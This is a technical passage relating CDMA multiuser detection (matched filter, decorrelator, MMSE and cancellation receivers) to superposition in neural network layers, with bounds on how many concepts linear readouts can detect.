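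After decorrelation, the weak phone keeps 75% of its signal-to-noise ratio when the correlation is 0.5, about 10% when it is 0.95, and 2% when it is 0.99, whatever the strong phone transmits. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, a phone of amplitude 1 would have errors in 2.3% of its bits if it had the channel to itself. With a decorrelator, the error rate is 4.2% at a correlation of 0.5 and 27% at 0.95.

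The same rule holds for any number of phones. Split a_i into a part that lies in the space spanned by the other signatures and a part r_i at right angles to that space. Tse and Hanly prove that the decorrelator's readout for phone i points along r_i. The resulting ratio is

SIR_i = p_i |r_i|² / σ² = p_i / (σ² (G⁻¹)_ii)

where (G⁻¹)_ii is the i-th diagonal entry of the inverse. Small overlaps therefore add up. If 50 other signatures are orthogonal to one another and each has a correlation of 0.1 with a_i, they take away half of its squared length, although any one of them alone would take 1%. A hundred of them would take all of it. In that case a_i is a combination of the other signatures, G has no inverse, and no readout can cancel all the others while still responding to phone i. This always happens to some phones when there are more phones than dimensions.

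Lupas and Verdú compared receivers by their near-far resistance. This is the share of its own power that a phone would need to reach the same error rate without interference, as the noise becomes very small and in the worst case over the other phones' powers. The matched filter's near-far resistance is zero whenever signatures overlap, and the decorrelator's is |r_i|², or 0.75 in the example. They found that the optimal joint detector does no better by this measure, even though its computation grows exponentially with the number of phones.

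That result covers only the worst case, which for the joint detector is an interferer weaker than the wanted phone, with ρ times its amplitude (here 0.5). Flipping both phones' bits then moves the received vector by a squared distance of 3, compared with 4 for flipping the wanted phone's bit alone, which gives the same 75%. Against an interferer of amplitude 4, the joint detector has no loss in the low-noise limit, while the decorrelator still loses a quarter.

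The decorrelator loses that quarter even when the other phone is silent. For two phones, its SIR exceeds the matched filter's only if the interferer's power is greater than σ²/(1 − ρ²). Below that threshold, the decorrelator adds more noise than the interference it removes. The threshold rises as the two signatures overlap more.

### The MMSE receiver

Both receivers have weaknesses because each accounts for only one of the two disturbances. The matched filter is the best readout when there is noise but no interference, and the decorrelator is best when there is interference but hardly any noise. The minimum mean squared error (MMSE) receiver accounts for both. Several groups proposed it for CDMA in the early 1990s, and Madhow and Honig analysed how it performs when the signals have very unequal powers.

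The definition asks for the readout vector w that makes the average of (w·h − x_i)² as small as possible. If the phones' bits and the noise are independent, setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives

C w = p_i a_i, so w = p_i C⁻¹a_i

where C is the covariance matrix of the received vector,

C = p_1 a_1a_1ᵀ + … + p_M a_Ma_Mᵀ + σ²I

This is the whitened matched filter in another form. Let S_i be the covariance of everything in h other than phone i, meaning the other phones and the noise, so that C = S_i + p_i a_ia_iᵀ. Multiplying C by the vector S_i⁻¹a_i gives

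C S_i⁻¹a_i = a_i + p_i a_i (a_iᵀS_i⁻¹a_i) = (1 + p_i a_iᵀS_i⁻¹a_i) a_i

The bracket is just a number, so C⁻¹a_i and S_i⁻¹a_i point in the same direction. The vector S_i⁻¹a_i is the readout from the theory of a single signal in correlated noise, with the other phones counted as part of the noise. Tse and Hanly derive the MMSE receiver in this way, by whitening the total interference and then projecting on the whitened signature. The ratio it achieves is the squared d-prime of that theory,

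SIR_i = p_i a_iᵀS_i⁻¹a_i

and no other linear readout has a higher one. The joint detector can still do better, because interference from a few phones that each send one of two values is not Gaussian.

The two readout vectors differ in length because the MMSE estimate shrinks toward zero when it is unreliable. On average it equals x_i times SIR_i/(1 + SIR_i), so with an SIR of 3 it averages three-quarters of the true value. The shrinkage doesn't change a bit's sign or the ranking of inputs, but it does matter when measuring a signal's strength.

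In terms of the Gram matrix, the receiver for all phones is

x̂ = (G + σ²P⁻¹)⁻¹ y

where P is the diagonal matrix of the powers. The formula differs from the decorrelator's by the term σ²P⁻¹, which keeps the inverse from exploding when signatures nearly coincide, and which guarantees that the inverse exists even when G itself has none. Guo uses this to put the linear receivers on a single scale. Replace σ² by an assumed noise variance that the engineer can choose freely. As it approaches zero, the formula turns into the decorrelator. As it grows without limit, the outputs become multiples of the matched filters'. At the true value the formula gives the MMSE receiver.

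For two phones the readout vector is proportional to a_1 − c a_2, with

c = ρ p_2 / (p_2 + σ²)

The matched filter has c = 0 and the decorrelator has c = ρ. With a correlation of 0.5 and a noise standard deviation of 0.5, the MMSE receiver subtracts 0.25 a_2 when the interferer has amplitude 0.5, and 0.49 a_2 when it has amplitude 4. The table gives the SIR of a phone with amplitude 1 in the same noise. Without interference, the SIR would be 4.

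| Interferer's amplitude | Correlation | Matched filter | Decorrelator | MMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 4.00 | 3.00 | 4.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 3.20 | 3.00 | 3.50 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2.00 | 3.00 | 3.20 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.24 | 3.00 | 3.02 |
| 0 | 0.95 | 4.00 | 0.39 | 4.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 2.10 | 0.39 | 2.20 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.39 | 1.11 |
| 4 | 0.95 | 0.07 | 0.39 | 0.45 |

As the interferer grows stronger, the MMSE receiver's SIR falls toward the decorrelator's but never below it. Madhow and Honig prove the general result that the MMSE readout becomes orthogonal to the signature of any interferer whose power goes to infinity. The MMSE receiver therefore has the same near-far resistance as the decorrelator. It also has the same limitation, since no linear receiver can recover a weak signal when a strong one has an almost identical signature.

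### Learning the receiver from data

The formula w = p_i C⁻¹a_i depends on the other phones' signatures only through C, the covariance of the received vector h. An engineer can estimate C by averaging hhᵀ over many received vectors, without knowing which phones are active, and so needs to know only one signature, a_i.

The receiver doesn't even need to know a_i if the phone first transmits a training sequence of bits that the receiver already knows. The average of x_i h is p_i a_i, because the other phones' bits are unrelated to x_i and cancel out. Solving C w = p_i a_i is then an ordinary least-squares regression of the known bits on the received vectors, so any method that fits such a regression finds the MMSE receiver. Madhow and Honig considered this the main advantage over earlier multiuser detectors, which had to explicitly know or estimate the interference.

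They tested the idea by calculation for signatures of 31 chips, with 10 interfering phones that were not synchronized with the wanted one. The power of all 10 ranged from equal to the wanted phone's to ten times as much. The matched filter's performance deteriorated even with only five interferers, two of them strong. The MMSE receiver with 31 weights performed so well with all 10 that, in their words, it "essentially eliminates the need for power control". This result leaves aside how long the weights take to learn.

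A receiver needs more dimensions to suppress interferers that are not synchronized with the phone it is trying to receive. During one bit from that phone, an unsynchronized interferer finishes one bit and starts another, and the two pieces of its signature act as two separate interferers. By Madhow and Honig's rule of thumb, 31 dimensions are enough to suppress 30 synchronized interferers but only 15 unsynchronized ones.

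Madhow and Honig also warn that the weights may not be unique. If there are fewer interferers than dimensions and little noise, C is nearly singular, and very different weight vectors have almost the same error. A receiver that updates its weights continually can then drift from one to another. They mention a fix called tap leakage, which gently pulls the weights back but slightly raises the error. Good performance on the training sequence therefore doesn't prove that the weights have settled on one direction.

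Learning 31 weights is slow, and longer signatures need more weights. Madhow and Honig therefore tried receivers that first reduce the received signal to a few numbers and learn weights only for those. With 7 weights instead of 31 and two interferers, near-far resistance depended heavily on the interferers' timing and was sometimes very small. The reduction discards directions before it is known which ones the receiver will need to cancel interference.

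A learned receiver is also fitted to the interference that was present when it learned. After the training sequence ends, the receiver usually keeps adapting by treating its own decisions as the true bits. If a strong new interferer suddenly appears, the old weights do not cancel it, so the receiver makes many wrong decisions and learns from them. Its performance may then degrade substantially. Honig's *Rapid Detection and Suppression of Multi-User Interference in DS-CDMA* describes this problem and proposes a separate "rescue" algorithm for it.

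### Successive interference cancellation

Cancellation takes a different route from the linear receivers. It detects one phone, reconstructs that phone's contribution to h, subtracts it, and moves on to the next. If D is the set of phones already decided, the input to the next decision is

y_i − [sum over all j in D of G_ij x̂_j]

where x̂_j is the decided bit times the phone's amplitude. The usual order is from the strongest phone to the weakest, because the strong ones suffer least from interference.

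The near-far example is ideal for this method. Without noise, the strong phone's matched filter outputs ±4 ± 0.5, which always has the right sign. With noise of standard deviation 0.5, the sign is still almost always right. Subtracting 0.5 x_2 from y_1 then leaves x_1 and the original noise, so the weak phone's error rate is 2.3%, the same as if it were alone. This remains true at a correlation of 0.95, where the decorrelator's error rate is 27%. Subtracting a known signal adds no noise, whereas a linear receiver can remove the interference only by ignoring everything along the strong signal's direction, including part of the weak signal.

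The method depends on correct decisions. If the receiver gets the strong phone's bit wrong, the subtraction doubles the interference on the weak phone from amplitude 2 to 4 instead of removing it. This can cause later subtractions to fail too, which engineers call error propagation. The risk is greatest when the phones have similar strengths. With two phones of amplitude 1, a correlation of 0.95 and the same noise, the first decision is wrong 23% of the time. The receiver also needs accurate amplitudes, because a 10% error in the strong phone's amplitude leaves interference of 0.2 in the weak phone's output.

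Several designs reduce the risk. Woodward, Ratasuk and colleagues (2002), in *Minimum Mean-Squared Error Multiuser Decision-Feedback Detectors for DS-CDMA*, combine cancellation with MMSE filters in two stages, so that the second stage can revise the first's decisions. If no errors propagate, their detector performs as well as if each phone had the channel to itself. Ge, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *Large-Dimensional Random Matrix Theory and Its Applications*, describe a version that decides all phones' symbols at once, subtracts the phones' estimated signals from one another and repeats. It scales each subtraction by how closely the previous round's decisions are expected to match the true symbols, so doubtful decisions have less influence. With well-chosen scales and little noise, it comes close to interference-free performance after a few rounds.

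In theory, error-correcting codes remove the problem. If the receiver decodes a phone's whole message before subtracting it, and the messages are long, wrong subtractions become vanishingly rare. Guo shows that successive decoding can then reach the highest total data rate any receiver could achieve, provided that an individually optimal detector handles the phones not yet decoded. For Gaussian symbols, an MMSE receiver is sufficient.

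### Large systems with random signatures

The formulas so far require a particular G, so it is hard to see how performance changes as more phones join. Tse and Hanly found much simpler expressions for random signatures whose entries are independent, with mean zero and variance 1/n. As M and n grow with the ratio β = M/n fixed, the SIR of each phone converges to a value that does not depend on which signatures were drawn.

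For the matched filter, the limit is

SIR_i = p_i / (σ² + β p̄)

where p̄ is the average power. The squared inner product of two random signatures averages 1/n, so M interferers together contribute M/n times their average power.

For the decorrelator, it is

SIR_i = (1 − β) p_i / σ² if β < 1, and 0 otherwise

The other signatures span a fraction β of the n dimensions, so a fraction 1 − β of the squared length of a random a_i lies outside their span.

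For the MMSE receiver, the SIR is the solution of

SIR_i = p_i / (σ² + β × average of [p_i p / (p_i + p SIR_i)])

where the average runs over the powers p of the other phones. If all powers are equal, this becomes a quadratic equation with the solution

SIR = (1 − β)p/(2σ²) − ½ + √[(1 − β)²p²/(4σ⁴) + (1 + β)p/(2σ²) + ¼]

With power 1 and noise variance 0.1, a phone without interference would have an SIR of 10. The formulas give the following values when other phones are present.

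| Phones per dimension, β | Matched filter | Decorrelator | MMSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.00 | 9.00 | 9.10 |
| 0.5 | 1.67 | 5.00 | 5.74 |
| 1 | 0.91 | none | 2.70 |
| 2 | 0.48 | none | 0.84 |
| 10 | 0.10 | none | 0.11 |

With half as many phones as dimensions, the MMSE receiver's SIR is more than three times the matched filter's. With ten times as many phones as dimensions, the two are almost equal, because the interference comes nearly equally from all directions and whitening has little to correct. The decorrelator does not exist when β is 1 or more, but using a pseudo-inverse instead gives an SIR of 0.83 at β = 2, by Guo's formula.

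The matched filter is optimal when interference is white, meaning equally strong in every direction. Tse and Hanly explain why random interference does not always become white in a large system. When the number of phones and the number of dimensions grow in proportion, some directions keep more interference than others, so a receiver that takes this into account keeps its advantage over the matched filter. If only the number of dimensions grew, the signatures would become nearly orthogonal, and if only the number of phones grew, the interference would average out to white noise.

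The MMSE formula also shows how much each interferer contributes to the denominator. Apart from the common factor 1/n, an interferer of power p adds p for a matched filter. For the MMSE receiver, it adds p_i p/(p_i + p SIR_i), which never exceeds p_i/SIR_i however strong the interferer is. For the decorrelator, it adds exactly p_i/SIR_i, even if the interferer is very weak.

From this Tse and Hanly calculate how many phones a cell can hold if each needs a given SIR, γ, and power control keeps their signals equally strong. When noise is negligible, the matched filter supports up to 1/γ phones per dimension, the decorrelator 1, and the MMSE receiver 1 + 1/γ. If γ is 10, these limits are 0.1, 1 and 1.1, so the matched filter wastes most of the capacity. If γ is 0.1, they are 10, 1 and 11, and the decorrelator wastes most of it. Which of the two simpler receivers is better therefore depends on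 the SIR each phone needs.

Nonlinear detection can greatly improve on all of these figures. For phones that send +1 or −1 at equal power, Guo's equation for the individually optimal detector gives an effective SIR of about 9.9 at β = 0.5 in the same noise, compared with 5.74 for the best linear receiver and 10 without interference. The derivation uses the replica method, a technique from statistical physics whose assumptions Guo did not prove for this problem. The gain comes from knowing that each symbol has one of only two values, but no receiver that uses a practical amount of computation is certain to achieve it.

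All these values are limits for infinitely large systems. In Tse and Hanly's simulations with 128 dimensions, the SIR for particular random signatures scattered around the predicted value by 1 or 2 decibels, or roughly 25% to 60%. The scatter did not shrink as more phones joined, so it was largest relative to the SIR when the SIR was low.

In these formulas, M is the number of phones transmitting at the same time. Ge and colleagues also discuss networks of mostly silent sensors, where the registered devices far outnumber the dimensions but the active ones usually do not. The receiver first identifies the active devices from known sequences they send before their data, then applies a matched filter or an MMSE receiver to those devices alone.

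## What changes when there are more concepts than dimensions?

When there are more phones than chips, some phones cannot have a decorrelator. The same is true of some concepts in a layer in superposition, which represents more concepts than it has dimensions. For example, if each latent in an SAE represents one concept, an SAE with 16,384 latents on the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B has about seven concepts per dimension.

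Below, M counts only concepts that the layer represents. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) studies toy networks in which some feature vectors have zero or near-zero length. It counts the rest with a participation ratio, which gives very short vectors little weight.

### The rank limit

Let V be the matrix whose columns are the M readout vectors. Entry (i, j) of the response matrix R = VᵀA is w_i·a_j, which is how strongly the readout for concept i responds to concept j. If every concept had an exact decorrelator, R would be the identity matrix, which has rank M. But R is the product of an M × n matrix and an n × M matrix, so its rank is at most n. If M exceeds n, no choice of directions and readouts gives every concept an exact decorrelator.

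A few concepts can still have one. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, describe each concept by its leverage,

ℓ_i = a_iᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹a_i

which lies between 0 and 1. It equals 1 exactly when some readout responds to concept i and to no other. The M leverages always add up to n, so at most n − 1 concepts can have a leverage of 1 if the others are to have any at all.

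For the remaining concepts, a linear readout can reduce interference but not eliminate it. If all concepts vary equally in strength and there is no noise, the readout (AAᵀ)⁻¹a_i/ℓ_i achieves the lowest possible ratio of interference power to signal power, 1/ℓ_i − 1. Borobia and colleagues point out that this readout is the Capon beamformer, a 1969 method from array processing, with AAᵀ in place of a measured covariance.

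### The Welch bound

How small can the overlaps be? L. R. Welch answered this in 1974 for sequences in multichannel communications, and according to Datta, Howard and Cochran (2009), in *Geometry of the Welch Bounds*, the result became a standard tool for designing radar and communication signals. For M directions of length 1 in n dimensions,

[sum over all i ≠ j of (a_i·a_j)²] ≥ M(M − n)/n

The proof uses the Gram matrix G. Its M diagonal entries are all 1, so its eigenvalues add up to M, and at most n of them are nonzero. For n numbers with a fixed total, the sum of squares is smallest when they are all equal, here M/n each, so the squared eigenvalues add up to at least n(M/n)² = M²/n. That sum equals the sum of all squared entries of G. Subtracting the diagonal's contribution of M shows that the squared off-diagonal entries add up to at least M(M − n)/n.

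There are M(M − 1) terms in the sum, and the largest cannot be smaller than the average. At least one pair of directions therefore has an overlap of

|a_i·a_j| ≥ √[(M − n)/(n(M − 1))]

This is the Welch bound, which is 0.019 for 16,384 directions in 2,304 dimensions. Even when overlaps are that small, their squares add up to at least 6.1 for the average concept. If all concepts varied equally in strength, a matched filter would on average pick up six times as much interference as signal. The interference on a given input depends on how many concepts are active.

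The total reaches its minimum when all n eigenvalues are equal, so AAᵀ = (M/n)I. A set of directions with this property is a tight frame, and it covers the space evenly. Reaching the bound on the largest overlap also requires every pair to overlap by the same amount, which makes the tight frame equiangular. Three directions at 120 degrees in a plane form an equiangular tight frame, with an overlap of −0.5 between each pair. A regular pentagon forms a tight frame that is not equiangular. Equiangular tight frames exist only for certain combinations of M and n, and *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) uses them to analyse the toy model of Elhage and colleagues.

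Borobia and colleagues prove that the same bound applies to the responses w_i·a_j to other concepts for any readouts with w_i·a_i = 1, not just the matched filter. The condition is needed because shrinking a readout also shrinks its interference. For the three directions at 120 degrees, the readouts a_1/10, a_2/20 and a_3/20 give responses to other concepts of at most 0.05 in size, a tenth of the Welch bound. But the responses to their own concepts shrink too, and scaling those back up to 1 returns the largest interference to 0.5.

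Reaching the bound also doesn't make concepts recoverable. Suppose a layer stores 2n concepts by using the same n perpendicular directions twice. These directions form a tight frame, so they reach the bound, but no readout of any kind can distinguish two concepts that share a direction.

### Evenly spread directions: a better estimate but the same detector

Shi and colleagues compare the matched filter with the best linear readout when there is no noise and the concepts' strengths are uncorrelated, with mean zero and the same variance v. If the directions form a tight frame, the squared error summed over all concepts is vM(M − n)/n for the matched filter and v(M − n) for the best linear readout. The matched filter's error is M/n times as large, or about seven times for the SAE above.

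That seems a strong reason to replace the matched filter, until one looks at what the better readout is. With AAᵀ = (M/n)I, the covariance of the activation vector is C = vAAᵀ = v(M/n)I. The MMSE formula then gives

w_i = vC⁻¹a_i = (n/M)a_i

The best linear readout is the matched filter multiplied by n/M. With ten concepts per dimension and v = 1, the errors for one concept are as follows.

| Estimate of x_i | Error from shrinking the signal | Error from interference | Total | Signal-to-interference ratio |
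|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always zero | 1 | 0 | 1 | none |
| Matched filter, a_i·h | 0 | 9 | 9 | 1/9 |
| Best linear readout, (n/M)a_i·h | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.90 | 1/9 |

The matched filter's error is nine times that of an estimate that ignores the activation vector and is always zero. The zero estimate has a smaller error than the matched filter whenever M is more than twice n. Dividing the matched filter's score by ten removes most of the error, but it shrinks the signal and the interference by the same factor.

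Shi and colleagues' M/n improvement is in reconstruction, and it does not help a monitor with detection. Multiplying every score and the threshold by n/M leaves every decision unchanged, so the two readouts have the same ROC curve, AUROC and d-prime.

The same thing happens in an overloaded mobile network. Buzzi and Poor (2007), in *Joint Receiver and Transmitter Optimization for Energy-Efficient CDMA Communications*, consider the case where there are more phones than chips and all signals arrive equally strong. If the phones keep adjusting their signatures to reduce the receivers' errors, the signatures settle into a tight frame. The covariance of the received signal is then a multiple of the identity matrix, even with white receiver noise, so whitening only rescales the signal. *Optimal sequences, power control, and user capacity of synchronous CDMA systems* (1999) covers phones with different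 quality requirements. If the network chooses signatures and powers optimally, "the linear MMSE receiver is just the corresponding matched filter".

Choosing the directions well can raise the signal-to-interference ratio more than switching to a better readout. On a tight frame with power p for each concept and noise variance σ², the matched filter and the MMSE readout both have a ratio of p/(σ² + p(M/n − 1)). With two concepts per dimension, a power of 1 and a noise variance of 0.1, the ratio is 0.91. For random directions under the same conditions, it was 0.48 for the matched filter and 0.84 for the MMSE readout.

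### Where uneven interference comes from

If concept i is uncorrelated with the others, its best linear readout is C⁻¹a_i, up to scale. This readout points along a_i exactly when a_i is an eigenvector of C. Otherwise, interference is stronger on one side of a_i than on another, and tilting the readout away from the stronger side improves detection.

One cause is that some concepts are stronger or more frequent than others. The covariance C depends on the variance of each concept's strength. A concept with strength 1 on a share q of inputs and 0 on the rest has variance q(1 − q), so one active on a quarter of inputs contributes 19 times as much to C as one active on 1%.

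Suppose that, in the example with three directions at 120 degrees, the noise variance is 0.1 and concept 1 has a power of 1. If the other two concepts also have a power of 1, the matched filter and the best linear readout both reach a signal-to-interference ratio of 1.67. If concept 2 instead has a power of 16, the ratio falls to 0.23 for the matched filter and 0.94 for the best linear readout. With a_1 = (1, 0), that readout is proportional to (1, 0.51), which is 27 degrees from a_1 and nearly perpendicular to a_2.

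Uneven directions have a similar effect. Random directions cover the space less evenly than a tight frame, so with equal powers and no noise, the matched filter picks up M/n units of interference per unit of signal, while the best readout picks up M/n − 1. Decorrelation therefore halves the interference when there are two concepts per dimension, but removes only 14% of it when there are seven.

Borobia and colleagues measured the directions in 40 published weight matrices, 24 of them SAE decoders and 16 from the layers of a language model, with between 4.5 and 85 directions per dimension. Even with the best linear readout for each direction, the average squared interference was 0.6% to 20% above the Welch limit. For equal numbers of random directions, it was within 0.05% of the limit. The excess seems to come from what the language models learned, since the interference was only 0.4% to 0.7%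 above the limit in SAEs trained on a randomly initialised copy of one small model.

These percentages compare the best readout with a theoretical limit, so they do not measure how much a matched filter would lose. Borobia and colleagues worked from the models' weights alone, which in effect treats all concepts as equally strong and equally frequent. A few strong or common concepts could make the interference far more uneven than these figures imply.

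Correlation is a further cause, since concepts that tend to occur together can concentrate their power along one axis.

### The toy model as a bank of matched filters

The network in *Toy Models of Superposition* compresses M strengths into n numbers, h = Ax, and then estimates the strengths as

x̂ = ReLU(Aᵀh + b)

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Elhage and colleagues use the transpose Aᵀ for decoding partly because it leaves no doubt about which direction represents a concept. The formula is also that of a simple radio receiver. The product Aᵀh is a bank of matched filters, one for each concept. A negative b_i then acts as a threshold, because any score below −b_i becomes zero. Scores above the threshold pass through, reduced by the same amount.

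Without the ReLU, this network never benefits from superposition. It stores the n most important concepts at right angles and drops the others, because storing another concept would add more error through interference than it would remove. With the ReLU, superposition can reduce error when few concepts are active. If only one is active, the ReLU sets any negative interference in the other readouts to zero, and a negative b also removes small positive interference.

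In a regular pentagon, for example, each direction has an overlap of 0.31 with its two neighbours and −0.81 with the other two. When one concept is active with strength 1, setting b to −0.31 makes the other four readouts zero, but it also lowers the active concept's readout to 0.69. The trained networks compensate with feature vectors longer than 1.

The output detects a single concept no better than the matched filter before it. Adding b_i and applying the ReLU never reverses the order of two scores and can only make different scores tie at zero, so the AUROC usually stays the same or falls. But the nonlinearity improves the estimates of the strengths and keeps small amounts of interference from reaching later computations.

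A linear decorrelator would not help much here either. When Elhage and colleagues trained a network to store up to 400 equally important and sparse concepts in 30 dimensions, the concepts' directions formed small groups at right angles to one another. The groups included opposite pairs, triangles, tetrahedra and pentagons. Each of these is a tight frame within its own few dimensions, so the best linear readout for its concepts is again a scaled matched filter.

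If one concept in the pentagon becomes more frequent than the others, the other directions move away from it, and if it becomes rarer, they move closer. Below a certain frequency, the network drops it and stores the remaining four as two opposite pairs. Similarly, *The Size of Optimal Sequence Sets for Synchronous CDMA Systems* recommends that in overloaded mobile networks, users who demand much higher data rates than the others get signatures free of interference, while the rest share the remaining dimensions.

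### Two concepts in one dimension

The smallest example of superposition stores two concepts in a single number, with a_1 = 1 and a_2 = −1, so that

h = x_1 − x_2

Shi and colleagues assume that each concept is active with probability q, independently of the other, and has strength 1 when active. They measure a readout of x_1 by R², the share of the variance in x_1 that the readout explains.

The best linear estimate of x_1 is q + h/2, which is the matched filter multiplied by n/M = ½, plus a constant. Its R² is 0.5 for every q, because making the concepts rarer shrinks the variance of the interference and the variance of x_1 by the same factor. On any tight frame without noise, the same calculation gives an R² of n/M, or 0.14 with seven concepts per dimension.

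The ReLU readout max(0, h) is right unless both concepts are active, in which case they cancel and it returns zero. This happens with probability q², so

R² = 1 − q²/(q(1 − q)) = 1 − q/(1 − q)

which approaches 1 as q becomes small. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* calls this non-linear superposition, meaning that a nonlinear decoder can recover the concept to the required accuracy and no linear one can.

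But a monitor only has to decide whether concept 1 is present, and the linear readout h is enough for that. With a threshold of 0.5, the monitor raises no false alarms and misses concept 1 only when concept 2 is also active.

| Probability q | R², best linear | R², ReLU | Hit rate of h with no false alarms | AUROC of h | AUROC after the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 50% | 0.875 | 0.750 |
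| 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.89 | 90% | 0.955 | 0.950 |
| 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 99% | 0.995 | 0.995 |

At q = 0.01, the same linear readout has a mediocre R² but an almost perfect AUROC. The ReLU lowers the AUROC because it gives a score of zero both to inputs with both concepts and to inputs with only concept 2, while h correctly ranks the inputs with both concepts higher. Shi and colleagues warn that a concept may be present in a layer even when a linear probe scores poorly. In this example, the linear probe detects the concept well despite its low R².

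### Three concepts in two dimensions

With three directions at 120 degrees, each active concept lowers the matched-filter scores of the other two by half its own strength.

| Strengths x_1, x_2, x_3 | Matched-filter scores | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 0.4, 0 | 0.8, −0.1, −0.7 | 0.8, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
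| 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

A single active concept is read exactly, whatever its strength. Two equally strong concepts are each read at half their true strength. In the third row, the weaker concept disappears because its strength is less than half the other's. This is the near-far problem again, but h still contains the information about the weaker concept. The three directions divide the plane into three sectors, and when at most two concepts are active, h lies in the sector between their directions. A joint detector that assumes at most two active concepts can therefore recover both strengths exactly.

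No detector can separate the last two rows. The three directions add up to zero, so raising all three strengths by the same amount leaves h unchanged. The layer therefore produces the same vector when all three concepts are fully active as when none is. Elhage and colleagues describe this arrangement as giving up the one pattern in which everything is active, which is the best pattern to lose when concepts are sparse. If each concept is active on 1% of inputs, independently of the others, all three are active together on one input in a million. Concepts that belong to the same subject, such as "Christmas", "December" and "snow", would be active together far more often.

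## How many concepts can be active before a readout fails?

Three concepts stored in two dimensions become unreadable when all three are active at once. A language model's layer may store a million concepts, but it has thousands of dimensions, so more concepts can be active at once before a readout fails. The limit depends on the decoder and on which inputs a guarantee of correct readout has to cover.

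The width n that a layer needs differs under three criteria for a successful readout. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, require one fixed linear readout per concept that works on every input with at most k active concepts. Vompa requires matched filters to work, with high probability, on a single set of active concepts when the feature directions are random. Compressed sensing requires recovery of every input with at most k active concepts but allows a nonlinear decoder.

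| Guarantee | Readout | Inputs covered | Width needed, up to constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues | One linear readout per concept | Every input with at most k active concepts | At most k² log M, at least (k²/log k) log(M/k) |
| Vompa | Matched filters | One active set, fixed before someone draws the directions at random | k log M is enough |
| Compressed sensing | Nonlinear sparse recovery | Every input with at most k active concepts | k log(M/k) is enough |

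### One linear readout for every input

Garg and colleagues consider a layer without noise, in which strengths lie between −1 and 1. They require every estimate w_i·h to be within ε of the true strength x_i, whichever k concepts are active. They can choose both the directions and the readouts.

Matched filters on random directions already achieve this. Let every entry of every direction be +1/√n or −1/√n at random. Two such directions overlap by more than μ with probability at most 2exp(−nμ²/2), and adding this up over all pairs shows that every overlap can stay below μ once n exceeds (4/μ²) ln M. The active concepts then contribute at most kμ to any readout. Setting μ = ε/k gives a sufficient width of

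n = (4k²/ε²) ln M

For a fixed number k of active concepts, the number stored can grow exponentially with the width, but having many active at once requires a lot of width. With a million concepts, 50 of them active and ε = 0.5, the formula gives about 553,000 dimensions, more than half the million needed to give each concept its own.

Garg and colleagues prove that a cleverer arrangement could reduce the k² by at most logarithmic factors, provided that M is larger than 5k³/ε². To prove this, they look for a readout that responds too strongly to too many other concepts.

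1. An input may contain concept i alone, so w_i·a_i must lie within ε of 1. Suppose that w_i also responds to 2k other concepts by more than ε/k each, in either direction. At least k of those responses have the same sign, and an input with just those k concepts active shifts the readout by more than ε. The proof therefore has to show that such a readout exists whenever n is too small.
2. The response matrix, with entries w_i·a_j, has rank at most n. A 2003 theorem by Alon states that an N × N matrix with ones on the diagonal and entries smaller than η elsewhere has rank at least of order log N/(η² log(1/η)). With η = ε/k, too small an n forces at least one pair of concepts to interfere by more than ε/k.
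3. One pair is not enough, but the same theorem applies to any part of the matrix. Every group of M/(4k + 1) concepts must therefore contain an interfering pair.
4. Draw a line between any two concepts that interfere. Turán's theorem gives the minimum number of lines in a graph when every group of a given size contains at least one. Here the minimum is 2kM. Spread over M readouts, that leaves at least one readout with 2k interfering concepts.

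The result also covers detection. Suppose each concept is either off or on with strength 1, and each readout has its own threshold. With the readouts scaled so that w_i·a_i = 1, the threshold must lie between 0, the score of an empty input, and 1, the score of the concept alone. Enough interfering concepts of one sign will push an inactive concept over its threshold or pull an active one below it, so the required width is of the same order. Adding a bias and a ReLU, or any other non-decreasing activation function, does not help, for the same reason that the toy model's ReLU does not improve detection.

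The requirement applies to the responses w_i·a_j, not to the overlaps a_i·a_j between feature directions. Garg and colleagues illustrate the difference with feature directions c_i + 3a* and readouts c_i + 3b*, where the c_i are nearly orthogonal and the shared vectors a* and b* are nearly orthogonal to each other and to every c_i. Any two feature directions then have a cosine similarity of about 0.9, and each readout is almost perpendicular to the direction it reads. The readouts still work because a* and b* are nearly orthogonal, but each is √10 times as long as c_i, so white noise in the layer would have √10 times the effect. If all vectors have length close to 1 and ε is small, each readout has to point nearly along its own feature direction, and different feature directions have to be nearly orthogonal.

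Borobia and colleagues calculate the limit for specific sets of directions. A linear readout with a threshold fails for a concept when some weighted average of activation vectors with the concept equals a weighted average of vectors without it. They use a linear programme to find the smallest number of active concepts, k, at which this happens. For random directions with two concepts per dimension, every concept remains detectable with up to 3 active concepts at a width of n = 50 and up to 8 at n = 400. The limit grows roughly as the square root of the width, which is consistent with the width having to grow as k².

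For the 40 published weight matrices described earlier, they used a calculation that takes less compute and gives a value of k at which at least one concept is certain to make every linear readout fail. This value ranged from 13 to 45 and was always 4 to 40 lower than for random directions of the same shape. These are worst cases, and an SAE may rarely or never receive the inputs that cause them.

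### One active set and random directions

Vompa's guarantee drops the demand that the readouts work on every input. Its assumptions are:

- The M feature directions are independent and uniformly distributed over all directions in the n-dimensional space.
- The active set, with at most k concepts, is fixed without reference to those directions.
- The strengths are at most 1 in size and do not depend on the directions either. They may depend on one another.

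Without noise, if

n ≥ (2k/ε²) ln(2M/δ)

then all M matched filters have interference of at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ.

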